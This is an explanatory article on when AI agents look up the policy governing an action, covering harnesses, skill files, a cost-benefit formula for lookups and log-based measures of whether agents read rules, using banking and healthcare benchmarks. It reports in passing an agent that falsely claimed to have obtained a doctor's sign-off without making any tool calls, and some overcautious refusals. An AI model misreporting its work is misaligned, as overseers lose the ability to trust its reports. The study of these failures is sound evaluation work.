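# When AI agents must decide for themselves to look up the applicable rule

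## What an agent does when it looks up a rule

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps by calling tools, such as a search, a file reader or a booking system. Companies use agents to answer customers and change account records, and developers are trying them on insurance approvals and other office work. Rules cover most of this work, including who gets a refund, which card a clerk may close and what a nurse must check before a request goes to the insurer. The agent's instructions often leave these rules out, so the agent has to decide for itself to look them up in a handbook, a knowledge base or a statute book.

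A governing rule is the passage of policy or law that determines whether, or how, the agent may take a given action. A governed action is one to which at least one such rule applies. Rule lookup, or consultation, means opening the text of the rule through a tool before acting. An agent under-consults when it takes a governed action without first opening the governing rule, even though the rule was available.

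### The agent, its context and its harness

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the input and acts on the output. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are examples. At each step the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the tools, the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls. The model responds with a message to the user or a tool call. If the response is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the result to the context and sends the updated context back to the model for the next step.

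A rule can therefore affect a step in only a few ways. Its text may be in the context, because the operator put it in the prompt or the agent opened a document containing it. Otherwise, the model may have learned something like it in training, or a program outside the model may enforce it.

The simplest place to put the rules is the system prompt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does this in a benchmark, or standard test, of customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, the agent has tools that read and change a company's database, and the scoring compares the database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state. The system prompt contains the domain's whole policy, so the agent never has to decide whether to look up a rule. An agent can still break a rule that is in its prompt, and Yao and colleagues recorded a case of this.

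In the same benchmark, the tools' code checked each call against some parts of the policy. Such a check works whether or not the agent knows the rule, but only for rules that a program can test. Code can compare a date with a deadline more easily than it can judge whether a customer's excuse is good.

A model learns a great deal about banks and airlines in training, before anyone gives it a policy. Yao and colleagues ran their tasks with the policy removed to test how well an agent could do with this general knowledge alone. General knowledge helps very little when the rules are private. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extended the benchmark to an invented bank with its own products and procedures, and agents without access to the bank's documents completed about 2% of the tasks. That figure slightly overstates the agents' need for the rules, because the documents also name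 many of the tools they needed. Relying on general knowledge is also risky, because it supplies a plausible answer where the bank's own rule may differ.

That leaves the document that the agent opens on demand.

### Why firms keep rules in documents

One obvious reason to have an agent look up rules, rather than put them all in its prompt, is their length. The invented bank's knowledge base runs to 698 documents and about 195,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a version of the benchmark for a public collection of AI tests, has an option that pastes the entire base into the system prompt, at about 215,000 tokens. This option needs a model with a large context and a generous usage limit. Even with such a model it may not help, since Shi and colleagues found that agents did worse with everything in the prompt than when they searched. Other rulebooks are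 larger still. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of American healthcare administration, gives agents a handbook of 1,290 documents covering workflows, software and medical and insurance policy.

A longer policy costs more to use, because the harness resends the context at every step and the operator pays for the policy each time. In the original τ-bench, the input prompt made up 95.9% of the agent's cost. Inspect Evals gives an example in which the airline tasks use about 60 million tokens with a small model, 58 million of them input. About 50 million of those input tokens were read from a cache, and providers usually bill cached tokens at a discount, so a shorter prompt saves less than the raw count suggests.

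Rules also change. Chen and colleagues point out that healthcare rules vary between insurers and shift over time, and Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, a post from the company behind the τ benchmarks, describes company knowledge bases as messy and constantly evolving. A firm that keeps a rule in one document can correct it once for every agent that opens it. IBM recommends separate instruction files to its customers for similar reasons, since they let different people maintain the parts of a complex agent independently and let several agents share a file without copies.

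Benchmarks have followed the practice. In the airline, retail and telecom tasks, the policy is still a single file in the prompt, but in the banking tasks the knowledge base is the policy. Under the banking system prompt, the agent must not make up policies and should search for relevant information "when appropriate", so it must judge for itself when to search.

### What a skill shows before the agent opens it

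Many agents now find their instructions through skills. A skill is a folder with a main file, SKILL.md. At first, the agent sees only the skill's name and description. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) compares writing a skill to preparing an onboarding guide for a new employee. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025.

Disclosure happens in stages. When a session starts, the harness loads the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt. If the model judges a skill relevant to the user's request, it calls a tool to read that skill's SKILL.md, and the full text enters the context. That file may refer to others, and the agent decides whether to open those too. In Anthropic's example, a skill for PDF documents keeps its instructions for filling in forms in a separate file, so the agent must make a second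 decision to read them.

Agent Skills' *Specification* allows 1,024 characters for a description. It estimates that the name and description together take up about 100 tokens, and recommends a maximum of 5,000 for the main file. Fifty skills would therefore take up about 5,000 tokens at the start of a session, while fifty full files at the recommended maximum would take up 250,000. The healthcare handbook in χ-Bench uses the same format on a large scale. Its top file serves as a table of contents that directs the agent to the part for its role, such as insurance reviewer or care manager.

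An agent decides whether to open a skill by reading a few lines of description, and if they don't make clear when the skill applies, it has no other reason to open it. Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions* warns that agents typically open skills only for tasks they cannot handle alone, so a plain request to read a PDF may not trigger a PDF skill even when the description fits perfectly. That habit is sensible for know-how, because an agent that can already read the file loses little by skipping the guide. But a rule often restricts something the agent already knows how to do, and being able to do a task is no evidence that it is allowed.

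Choosing a skill also competes with the agent's other work. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) note in *Lost in Implicit Routing* that agents have no separate stage for picking skills and must do it while they plan, inspect files and solve the task. In their experiments with large skill libraries, agents left unopened many skills that the same models picked correctly when picking was their only job.

### From the request to the action

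One of the banking tasks shows what a complete lookup involves. A customer has lost a wallet containing bank cards and asks the agent to freeze a card. The policy for that card and constraints from its transaction history require the agent to cancel the card instead. To act correctly, the agent has to notice that a rule may apply, find it, read it, retrieve the facts it depends on, and apply it to them.

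The agent has to **notice** that a lost card is the kind of event for which a bank will have a procedure. The customer's message doesn't mention a policy, the request is clear and comes from the person entitled to make it, and a freeze looks like the cautious choice. An agent that fails to notice freezes the card and reports success without searching for a policy.

The agent may have searched for a tool rather than a rule. The banking tasks include 51 tools that appear only in the documents, and an agent must find and unlock one before using it. An agent that has already decided to freeze the card may therefore search for the freezing tool, read how to call it, and call it without checking whether it should freeze this card.

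New information can also make another rule relevant partway through a conversation. Sierra reports that the weakest agents search once at the start and rely on those results, while the strongest search again when the situation changes, such as when a customer mentions a medical emergency. Shi and colleagues print a run of a related task in which the customer at first hoped to find a missing wallet, and the agent froze two debit cards. Later the customer gave up and asked for new ones. The agent searched the knowledge base again and then told the customer that one of the accounts has a 48-hour wait between closing a card and ordering its replacement.

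**Finding.** The customer talks about freezing a card, but the relevant passage is about cancelling one, so a query in the customer's words can miss it. In the printed run, one of the agent's opening queries was about freezing, locking and replacing a card, and another was about the procedure for closing one. The search tool returns ten documents per query, and the agent can query any number of times. When this step fails, the log contains a search followed by an action, but the governing document is not in the search results. The query may have been poor, or the agent may have stopped after one attempt and treated the lack of a prohibition as permission.

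When a search tool returns whole documents, the agent finds and reads a document in one step. When the agent works through a file system, as in one version of the banking test, reading is a separate step. The agent can print the first twenty lines of a file, or a matching line with two lines on either side, and never reach the exception further down. With skills, the agent may open the main file but not the one that contains the condition. The tasks in τ-Knowledge draw on 18.6 documents on average, so an agent can also read one relevant policy in full and miss another that changes the result.

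**Retrieving the facts.** Even with the card policy in front of it, the agent cannot tell whether to freeze or cancel the card until it calls the tool that returns the card's transactions. An agent can look up the rule perfectly and still miss this fact check. In another banking task, the system has reported that a customer's dispute is under review, but the customer then says that all disputes have been approved and asks for the credits. Many agents pay the credits without checking.

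Facts and rules depend on each other. The bank's procedure for closing a credit card lists the facts to check: open disputes, replacement cards on order, the age of the account, and the balance. An agent that gathers facts before reading the procedure can only guess at that list. But the agent may also need a fact to find the right rule, as when the waiting period for a new card depends on the account's tier. An agent often has to repeat the steps of finding rules and gathering facts.

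**Applying.** The last step is to apply the policy to the transactions, cancel the card, and explain to the customer why a request for a freeze has ended in a cancellation. An agent can have both the policy and the transactions in context and still freeze the card, because it misread a condition or gave more weight to the customer's wish. Even when Shi and colleagues placed every required document in the context, the best model they tested completed fewer than 40% of the tasks. In a long conversation, an agent could also lose the text of a rule before acting on it, because their harness deleted the oldest search results when the context overflowed and left a note that the agent could repeat the query. Such overflow was rare, occurring with one model in 1 to 3% of runs.

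Under-consultation covers the failures of noticing, finding and reading, because in each the agent acts without opening the passage that governs the action. This includes looking at the wrong part of the right file. If the agent opened the rule but did not retrieve a fact needed to apply it, the failure is a missed fact check. If the agent had both the rule and the fact but acted against the rule, it broke a rule it had read.

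The card ends up frozen in every case, so neither the customer nor a test that checks only the final state of the database can distinguish the faults. The difference matters to the builder because a clearer skill description may help an agent that never opened the policy but won't help one that read the policy and accepted the customer's account of the facts. If the card's history had permitted a freeze, the agent that never opened the policy would have reached the correct result anyway.

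## Deciding when a lookup is worth its cost

A lookup that only confirms what the agent was about to do changes nothing for the customer, and the operator still pays for it. Skipping lookups saves that money but lets some wrong actions through. Decision theorists weigh this tradeoff using the value of information. Evidence is worth getting when it improves the expected result by more than it costs. *ToolGate* (2026), a paper on agents that work with images, applies this test to tool calls and credits it to Howard (1966).

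### The rule and a worked example

Let p be the chance that the governing rule differs from what the agent would do by default, d the chance that a lookup finds the rule and the agent then applies it, L the loss from acting wrongly, and c the cost of looking. An agent that acts at once has an expected loss of p·L. An agent that looks first pays c, and still acts wrongly if the rule differs and the lookup fails, so its expected loss is c + p·(1 − d)·L. Looking is the better choice when

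p·d·L > c.

Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop, a wrong refund costs the shop $60, a lookup succeeds seven times in ten, and each lookup costs five cents. Then d·L is $42, and a lookup is worth its cost whenever p is above 0.05/42, or about 0.0012. The agent should look up the rule unless it can be about 99.9% sure that the shop's rule matches its habit. If p is 5%, each lookup saves $2.10 on average, which is 42 times its cost.

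Five cents is a realistic allowance for a lookup. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) prices search calls at $5 per thousand, or half a cent each. At $3 per million input tokens, the remaining four and a half cents pay for 15,000 tokens. Ten documents of average length from the fictional bank in τ-Knowledge come to about 2,800 tokens, so the harness could send them to the model five times. If only 35% of lookups succeeded (d = 0.35), the threshold would double to 0.24%, but the refund agent should still nearly always look up the rule.

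### What moves the threshold

The same formula gives very different answers when the circumstances change. The amounts below are assumptions chosen to show the size of each effect.

| Situation | Change from the single refund | Looking pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Single refund | none | 0.12% |
| Twenty refunds under one rule | one reading protects $1,200 | 0.006% |
| Refund that staff can reverse | average loss falls to $7.80 | 0.9% |
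| Permanent deletion of records | loss rises to $5,000 | 0.0014% |
| Refund while the customer waits | cost of looking rises to $0.25 | 0.6% |
| $1 courtesy credit while the customer waits | cost $0.25, loss $1 | 36% |

An agent can look up a rule once and apply it to many actions. An agent with the wrong habit will probably repeat its mistake in every refund in the batch, so a single lookup can prevent all twenty losses. The benefit lasts only while the text stays in the context, so the agent has to look up the rule again in a new session.

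Wrong actions cause smaller losses when they can be reversed. The assumption in the table is that staff catch 90% of wrong refunds in time and spend $2 correcting each one. Nobody can correct a permanent deletion, so even a one-in-70,000 chance justifies a lookup in that case.

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, score each option as the chance of success, minus a weighted interaction cost, minus a separate weighted term for the chance that an irreversible action goes through without the required authorization. The agent can ask the user, search, act reversibly or commit irreversibly. To compare these options, they copied the environment at 1,036 decision points, forced each permitted option in turn and let the agent finish, which gave 3,115 outcomes. Unauthorized irreversible actions followed 4.8% of the forced searches and 3.7% of the forced irreversible commitments.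 The comparison is rough, because relatively few decision points allowed an irreversible commitment and the agents ran on small models. Still, searching first clearly did not guarantee that the agent would avoid a bad commitment, which means d in the formula is well below 1.

Delay adds to the lookup's cost, c. If a lookup takes ten seconds and each second costs the shop two cents in goodwill, the delay adds 20 cents, and the refund agent should still look in most cases. The delay matters much more for a $1 credit, and an agent that is fairly sure of the usual practice should pay it at once. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a related choice, whether to ask the user a question, by weighing the expected gain against the user's effort. In four domains, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives,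 by up to 1.36 points of utility where questions demanded a lot of effort.

### Estimating p without having read the rule

An operator can write down L and c in advance, but the agent has to estimate p, the chance that the rule differs from what the agent would do by habit, before it has seen the rule. Past runs help little because, as *ToolGate* points out, each run shows what happened after the agent made a call or after it skipped one, but never both. For example, an agent that issues a refund without looking up the policy and hears no complaint still doesn't know whether the refund was allowed.

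Researchers can see both outcomes by running each task with and without the tool. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, did this with a web search tool and a calculator, and then let the models decide when to use them. In one task, the models described 500 entities from real chat logs. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it chose. An ideal policy would have scored 0.94, though part of that gap is luck, since the policy chooses the better option for each entity after seeing both results. The model searched for 32% of the entities and the ideal policy for 39%, so the model searched about as often as it should have, but often for the wrong entities.

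An operator can estimate p in a similar way by having the agent decide a sample of past cases without the policy and comparing its decisions with what the policy requires. If the habit is often wrong, a few dozen cases will show it. Showing that lookups are unnecessary takes many more. For the refund agent, the operator would need about 2,500 matches in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that p is below the threshold.

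### The model's confidence

The obvious approach is for the agent to look up the rule when its confidence is low and act without looking when its confidence is high. For general knowledge, there is decent evidence of a usable signal for when a model needs help. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a simple linear classifier could predict from a model's internal activations, before the model wrote anything, whether a task needed a tool. Using that signal cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. Wu, Lee and colleagues also trained small classifiers on internal activations, and for most models these predicted the need for help better than the model's own answer when asked.

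Models make poor use of what they know, though. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined two small models trained to search while answering questions. The models could have answered from memory in 20.2% and 27.7% of the steps where they searched. In the steps where they did not search, 63% and 34% of what they wrote was wrong. Each model searched both too much and too little, so making it search more often or less often would reduce one error and increase the other.

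Local rules pose a deeper problem because a model can be confident about the usual rule without knowing that a local one overrides it. Suppose most shops accept returns for 30 days, but one shop accepts electronics for only 14. A customer wants to return headphones there after three weeks. The model is confident that the customer is due a refund, which would be true at most shops. Nothing in the request shows that this shop is different, and if its policy is private, nothing in the model's training does either.

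The same limit appeared in the experiments by Wu, Lee and colleagues. Their classifiers could predict whether a model needed help, but couldn't reliably predict whether a particular tool would provide it, because that depends on what the tool returns. With a private rule, almost everything depends on that result. The model's activations may well show that shops usually have refund policies, but they can't show how many days this particular shop allows.

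*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents making a different decision, whether to revise their work after a user objects. Their confidence was a good guide when it rested on a concrete check, such as a passing software test, but could mislead when they were guessing. For a firm's rule, the concrete check is opening the document. Confidence can therefore help an agent decide whether to search again after a first reading, but it is a weak reason to skip that reading. Even perfectly calibrated confidence of 99% leaves p at 1%, about eight times the refund agent's threshold.

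### Money, personal data and deletion

An operator can instead tie the lookup to the kind of action, for example by telling the agent to open the relevant policy before any call that pays out money, discloses personal data or deletes a record. The agent then doesn't have to estimate p for each case, and the operator can choose which actions require a lookup based on losses and error rates it already knows.

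*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how far models react to such features unprompted. The study concerns checking with the user rather than looking up a rule, but the features that should make an agent ask are largely the ones that make L high. Ten models judged pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ in one respect, such as whether the agent would move a file to the trash or delete it permanently. When the action was made irreversible, the share of cases in which a model acted fell by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, depending on the model. When the stakes were raised, it fell by 0 to 65 points. Some of this variation comes from the test itself, since 13 of the 24 pairs on stakes and reversibility also changed something else.

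Money is the easiest class to handle, because the amount usually appears in the tool call and the operator can set a minimum that triggers a lookup. If p is 2% and the other figures stay as in the refund example, a lookup is worthwhile for any amount above $3.57. Spending rules can also differ from person to person. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) studied agents that buy things automatically and found that, without a person's written policy, a model made the same decision for everyone. Adding the policy to the prompt reduced unsafe purchases in all sixteen models tested, but the rate of missed purchases, where the agent should have bought without asking, rose from 0.15 to 0.36. Triggering lookups by amount will probably cause some of the same overcaution.

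Personal data is harder to handle because nobody can take back a disclosure and the tool call contains no amount from which to judge the loss. The trigger also has to cover tools that send messages or open records, which an agent uses constantly, so personal data is likely to produce the most lookups. A fixed trigger may also help most here, because in Pochampally's pairs, whether other people would see the result had almost no effect on most models' willingness to act, although visibility is only a rough stand-in for privacy.

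Deletions are rare enough that looking up the rule before each one adds little work. The trigger for a lookup should depend on the tool and its arguments, because moving a file to the trash and erasing it may use the same tool with a different setting. Alarming words are a poor substitute for that trigger. Pochampally wrote a rule that asked permission whenever a scenario contained one of 14 risk words. It agreed with human annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed between the two scenarios in only 9 of 48 matched pairs.

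It also matters whether the agent's instructions state when to look up a rule. Every model stopped to ask less often when carrying out a task with tools than when judging a proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. When an explicit written policy determined the correct decision, the three models tested on this scored between 97.3% and 100%. An instruction to open the refund policy before every refund should therefore work better than one to search "when appropriate", although these tests did not include lookups.

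Fixed classes miss some cases that need a lookup. The lost bank card case falls into none of the three classes, since a freeze moves no money, discloses nothing and is normally reversible, yet the bank's policy required a cancellation. An operator who uses class triggers still needs the agent to judge for itself when to look things up in cases outside those classes.

### The case against always looking

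Xie and colleagues give the best evidence against having an agent search before everything it does, even when each search uses few resources. They built a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable because the answer is unknown, the question rests on a false premise, or it leaves out something essential. Nine models answered with and without a search tool.

For six of the models, they also measured how many searches were necessary. They took the questions a model had handled correctly and removed its searches one at a time to find the smallest number that still gave a correct response. The models averaged 0.620 searches per question when 0.364 would have been enough, an excess of about 70%. That is about a quarter of a search per question, which costs only about a tenth of a cent at their price. The method leaves out questions the model got wrong, some of which might have needed more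 searching.

Allowing more searches can use many more tokens without improving accuracy. When Xie and colleagues let the model o4-mini search up to three times, its overall accuracy rose from 57.4% to 60.9%. When they allowed nineteen searches, accuracy was 60.1%, and the model used the equivalent of more than 9,000 tokens per correct response, up from 722 without search.

The value-of-information rule also implies when to stop searching. Suppose the refund agent starts with p at 5%, and each search has a 70% chance of finding a differing rule if there is one. If every search finds nothing, p falls to about 1.6% after the first, then to 0.5%, 0.14% and 0.04%. The fourth search is barely worth its five cents, and a fifth is not worth it. In practice, a reworded query often misses for the same reason as the first, so the later searches are worth less than this calculation suggests.

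The more serious objection is that searching can make a good decision worse. In the study by Xie and colleagues, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions that models correctly declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. The content of the retrieved text explains much of this drop. Models declined 16 to 20% of the time when the text contained only misleading support for an answer, compared with at least 89% when it contained only signs that the question had no answer. Company handbooks seldom list the questions they don't cover, so an agent that searches one for a rule that doesn't exist is likely to find a related rule and may apply it.

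The formula can include this risk. Let h be the chance that a lookup turns a correct default into a wrong action. Looking then pays when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·h·L.

With h at 1%, the refund agent's threshold rises from 0.12% to 1.5%. Raising L barely lowers the threshold, because L now appears on both sides, and it stays above 1.4% however large the loss. For open web search, h may be far higher. In the entity task of Wu, Lee and colleagues, search worsened one model's answers in 32% of the cases it had handled well without search. Searching a firm's own handbook should do less damage than searching the web, and local rules probably differ from an agent's habits in more than 1.5% of cases, so the refund agent should still look. But where a mistake would cause a very large loss, the operator gains more from making the right rule easier to find than from demanding more searches.

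### How people decide whether to learn the law

Economists of law have studied the same choice in people. Shavell (1988), in *Legal Advice about Contemplated Acts*, analysed the decision to obtain advice before acting. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared rules, whose content lawmakers settle in advance, with standards, whose content courts settle afterwards. For example, a 14-day return limit is a rule, while "within a reasonable time" is a standard. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret when someone is deciding how to act. People are more likely to do what the law intends when they can work out at little expense how it applies to them. A definite limit raises d for an agent, since an agent that finds "a reasonable time" still has to guess.

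Kaplow (1995) shows in *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* that complex rules allow finer control of behaviour but take more effort to understand, so some people choose not to learn them. An agent can read a long policy for cents where a person might have to pay a lawyer, so it has much less excuse for not learning the rules. But an agent may have to reread a rule in every session, whereas a person who has learned it usually remembers it.

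The value of legal advice to the person seeking it can differ from its value to society. In *Private versus Socially Optimal Provision of Ex Ante Legal Advice*, Kaplow and Shavell (1992) found that under strict liability, where people pay for any harm they cause, they seek the right amount of accurate advice about their liability. Under a negligence rule, where they pay only if they were careless, they seek too much.

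An agent has no money of its own at stake, so the operator has to decide whose losses count in L. If L includes only the shop's losses, an agent that wrongly refuses a $60 refund appears to have saved money, so under the formula it has no reason to check the policy before refusing.

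## Measuring from run logs whether the agent read the rule

After deciding which actions should require a lookup, an operator still needs to check whether the agent does it. The final state of the database doesn't show this, and the agent's own report can be false. In one run of χ-Bench, the healthcare benchmark, an agent said it had routed a request, reviewed it and obtained a doctor's sign-off, but it had made no tool calls. If the harness logs each tool call with its time and result, the operator can work out which rules the agent opened and when.

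### From the log to the numbers

For each task, the operator lists every rule that applies and the action it governs, ideally before reading any logs, so that the documents the agent opened don't influence the list. For each banking task in Shi and colleagues' τ-Knowledge, two reviewers who had not written the task checked that its list of required documents was complete and minimal. They also worked through at least one correct run of the task by hand. Chen and colleagues took their lists from the policy citations in each task's scoring rubric and kept a candidate task only if every expected action traced back to a policy section.

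The operator then searches the log for each rule on the list and has to decide what counts as opening it. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026), an audit of biomedical research agents, keeps separate records of the documents a search returned, the documents the agent read, and the sentences it cited. A document can be in the first record and not the second, for example when a search tool returns only titles. *AtlasNav* (2026), a study of agents that search large document collections, does not accept a filename, a path, a preview or a failed tool output as sufficient. It also ignores anything in the retrieval system that never reached the model.

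The order of events also matters, because a rule that the agent opens after acting cannot have guided the action. *AtlasNav* goes through each log in time order and, at each point, counts only what the agent had seen by then. In long sessions, the operator should also check that the rule was still in the context when the agent acted. Chen and colleagues had agents work through 25 tasks in one session, and the harness Codex, running GPT-5.5, shortened its context five times on average in one of the three domains. A policy that the agent opened for an early task could have been removed from the context before a later one.

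Two figures summarise the result. The first, policy-read recall, is the share of a task's required policies that the agent opened during its run. The second is the share of governed actions that the agent took without the governing rule in context.

Suppose a customer returns some headphones and then asks to close their account. The agent takes four governed actions, and five policies apply to them.

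| Action | Governing policies | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Refund the headphones | Electronics returns | Opened before the refund |
| Waive the return postage | Return postage | Opened after the waiver |
| Add a $10 courtesy credit | Courtesy credits | Title appeared in search results, never opened |
| Close the account | Account closure; unused store credit | Nothing |

The agent opened two of the five policies, so its policy-read recall is 40%. It opened only one of them before taking the action that policy governs, so recall falls to 20% when order is checked. A script that counts any appearance of a policy's name would wrongly credit the courtesy credits policy as well and report 60%. The agent took three of its four actions (75%) without the rule in context. This percentage comes closest to measuring under-consultation because it counts actions, which are what cost the shop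 money. When two policies govern one action, as with closing the account, the operator should treat the action as covered only if both were in context.

Neither figure falls when an agent reads too much. An agent that prints the entire handbook before every task has perfect recall, so the operator should also record how many documents or tokens it read. The number of searches is a poor substitute for either figure. On the banking tasks, Sierra counted 19.4 searches per task for GPT-5.2 and 9.1 for GPT-5.5, which completed 12 percentage points more of the tasks.

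The logs should also come from work the agent did itself. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose experience from an earlier task had gone out of date, and recorded whether they read back the stored data after their first write. When the agents had done the earlier task themselves, 30% read the data back. When the researchers wrote the earlier task for them, 84% did so if it included a read-back and 17% if it didn't. Reading back checks a fact rather than a rule, but agents probably copy rule lookups from earlier examples too. A test that begins with a sample conversation in which someone consults the policy will therefore tend to overstate how often the agent does so in real work.

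### Recall in 6,750 healthcare runs

Chen and colleagues have published the largest of these counts. Their benchmark has 75 tasks, 25 in each of three domains. In prior authorization, the agent works for a clinic and asks an insurer to approve a treatment. In utilization management, it works for the insurer and reviews such requests. In care management, it acts as a nurse who contacts patients, asks whether they want to join a support programme and writes a care plan. The agent works in a simulation of 20 healthcare applications. It is told its role and the case, and has to find the procedure in the 1,290-document handbook.

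They tested 30 combinations of harness and model three times on every task, for a total of 6,750 runs. The models date from the first half of 2026. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, completed 28.0% of the tasks, and all the combinations together completed 12.8%. A policy counted as read if the agent accessed it at any point in the run, even after acting, with a file reader, a text search or a command that prints a file.

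Mean policy-read recall was only 29.3%, partly because of how one domain cites its policies. In prior authorization, the required lists refer to steps in a decision tree by code, and these codes rarely appear word for word in the agents' logged actions. An agent could open the right policy and get no credit because the code was missing from the log. Recall in that domain was 2.5% in successful runs and 1.5% in failed ones, which can hardly be an accurate measure of how much the agents read. In the other two domains, recall was roughly 64% for care management and 22% for utilization management, an average of about 43%. An operator can avoid the problem by matching each code to the file and passage it refers to before calculating recall.

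Within each domain, successful runs had higher recall than failed runs. In the pooled figures, however, they had slightly lower recall, which misleadingly suggests that reading the policy doesn't help the agent or even hurts it.

| Domain | Successful runs | Recall | Failed runs | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 298 | 2.5% | 1,952 | 1.5% |
| Utilization management | 419 | 26.3% | 1,831 | 21.0% |
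| Care management | 147 | 82.3% | 2,103 | 62.9% |
| All | 864 | 27.6% | 5,886 | 29.5% |

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Agents read most of the required policies in care management but seldom succeeded there, often because the patient had refused to enrol. Care management accounts for 36% of the failed runs and only 17% of the successful ones, so its high recall raises the average for failures much more than the average for successes. Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to failures being concentrated in prior authorization, but their own counts don't support this, since prior authorization accounts for about a third of both groups. If each domain has equal weight, recall is 37.0% in successful runs and 28.5% in failed ones. An operator who pools refunds, account closures and address changes could see the same misleading reversal.

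The mix of domains also affects recall by type of failure. A language model summarised most of the failed runs, and Chen and colleagues sorted the failures into seven types. The last column below shows the recall each type would have if only the domain mattered. It is an average of the domains' recall in failed runs, weighted by the number of failures of that type in each domain.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Recall | Expected from domain alone |
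|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.8% | 66.4% | 50% |
| Clinical reasoning | 35.4% | 44.0% | 38% |
| Incomplete workflow | 23.3% | 24.9% | 26% |
| Refused, looped or ran out of time | 15.6% | 22.6% | 26% |
| Policy compliance | 13.2% | 18.5% | 18% |
| Tool error | 10.7% | 14.0% | 26% |
| Harness fault | 1.0% | 12.7% | 26% |

In a policy-compliance failure, the agent got the wording of a criterion wrong. Chen and colleagues take the 18.5% as a sign that these agents had skipped the policy. That may be true of many runs, but the domain alone predicts 18%, so the figure adds nothing beyond that. The sorting was also rough, because for many runs a program assigned this type whenever the summary contained words such as "policy", "section" or "wording".

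In a clinical-reasoning failure, the agent had the relevant facts but judged them wrongly. In a hallucination, it recorded something that the material in front of it contradicted or did not support. Recall for both types is higher than expected from the domain, which is consistent with agents reading the rules and then breaking them, though there were only 48 hallucinations. Recall is lowest in runs ended by a tool error or a crash. Many of these runs probably stopped before the agent had time to read much, so the failure may well have caused the low recall.

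### Whether more reading brings more success

Across the 30 combinations of harness and model, the rank correlation between mean recall and success rate was 0.77, where 1 would mean that both ranked the combinations identically. Chen and colleagues conclude that access to the handbook is necessary but not sufficient. The correlation fits that conclusion but doesn't establish it, because a more capable model may read more policies and also make better decisions for unrelated reasons, and a harness that crashes often will lower both figures.

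Other tests have not found such a close link. *Skill Coverage* (2026) measured the share of the behaviour described in skill files that agents carried out. Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 completed almost the same share of tasks, 53.3% and 52.9%, but covered 43.6% and 38.7% of the described behaviour. The combination of agent and model with the lowest success rate, 33.0%, covered 43.7%. When the researchers compared tasks instead of combinations, successful runs did tend to cover more. Coverage measures what agents do after opening a skill, so it could differ from policy-read recall even if both are accurate.

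Comparing agents on the same question controls for task difficulty. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined 366 questions for which some agents found the key evidence and others did not. Agents that found it answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not. The agents that answered correctly also made 14 fewer searches on average. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation across combinations, although the agents that found the key evidence may also have known more about the subject and so written better queries. The effect is likely to be smaller for rules, because an agent can follow a rule by habit without opening it but can rarely guess the answer to an obscure question.

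Removing the rules tests more directly whether they affect the agent's success. Chen and colleagues took out parts of the handbook and ran every task again using Codex with GPT-5.5. In utilization management, where the agent acts as the insurer's reviewer, removing the part on the domain's procedures cut the success rate from 32.0% to 17.3%, while removing the medical library made little difference. In prior authorization, the agent did somewhat better with both parts removed than with only one removed. With one part left, it kept checking and refused to submit the request when it was unsure, whereas with neither, it submitted the request and the scoring accepted it.

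### Recall and supplied documents in the banking tasks

Shi and colleagues also supplied the required documents for their 97 banking tasks. Their measure, document recall, is the share of a task's required documents that appear in the agent's context during the run. It differs slightly from policy-read recall because the required documents include product details and tool instructions as well as rules. It doesn't check order either.

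With the same search tool, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 57% recall and GPT-5.2 without reasoning reached 28%, or about eleven of the required documents compared with five on an average task. The difference must come from how the models wrote their queries and when they stopped searching. Claude completed 18.3% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 completed 8.3%.

When the agents received exactly the required documents in their context, these success rates rose to 39.7% and 15.7%, roughly double what both models achieved by searching. No other model did better than 39.7%. Without the knowledge base, agents succeeded only about 2% of the time, on two tasks that test whether the agent avoids inventing an answer when the information doesn't exist. The documents were therefore necessary for nearly everything. Most runs still failed with them, so an agent that retrieved every required document would usually have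 got these tasks wrong.

Supplying only the required documents also saves the agent from reading hundreds of irrelevant ones, so only part of the gain comes from having the right text. With the whole knowledge base in the prompt, recall was 100% by definition, but the best success rate was about 12%. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, one of the two models to reach that figure, completed 32.7% of the tasks with only the required documents. A document's presence in the context is therefore weak evidence that the agent used it. When a harness loads many rules at once, recall measures the harness's behavior and gives little information about the agent's.

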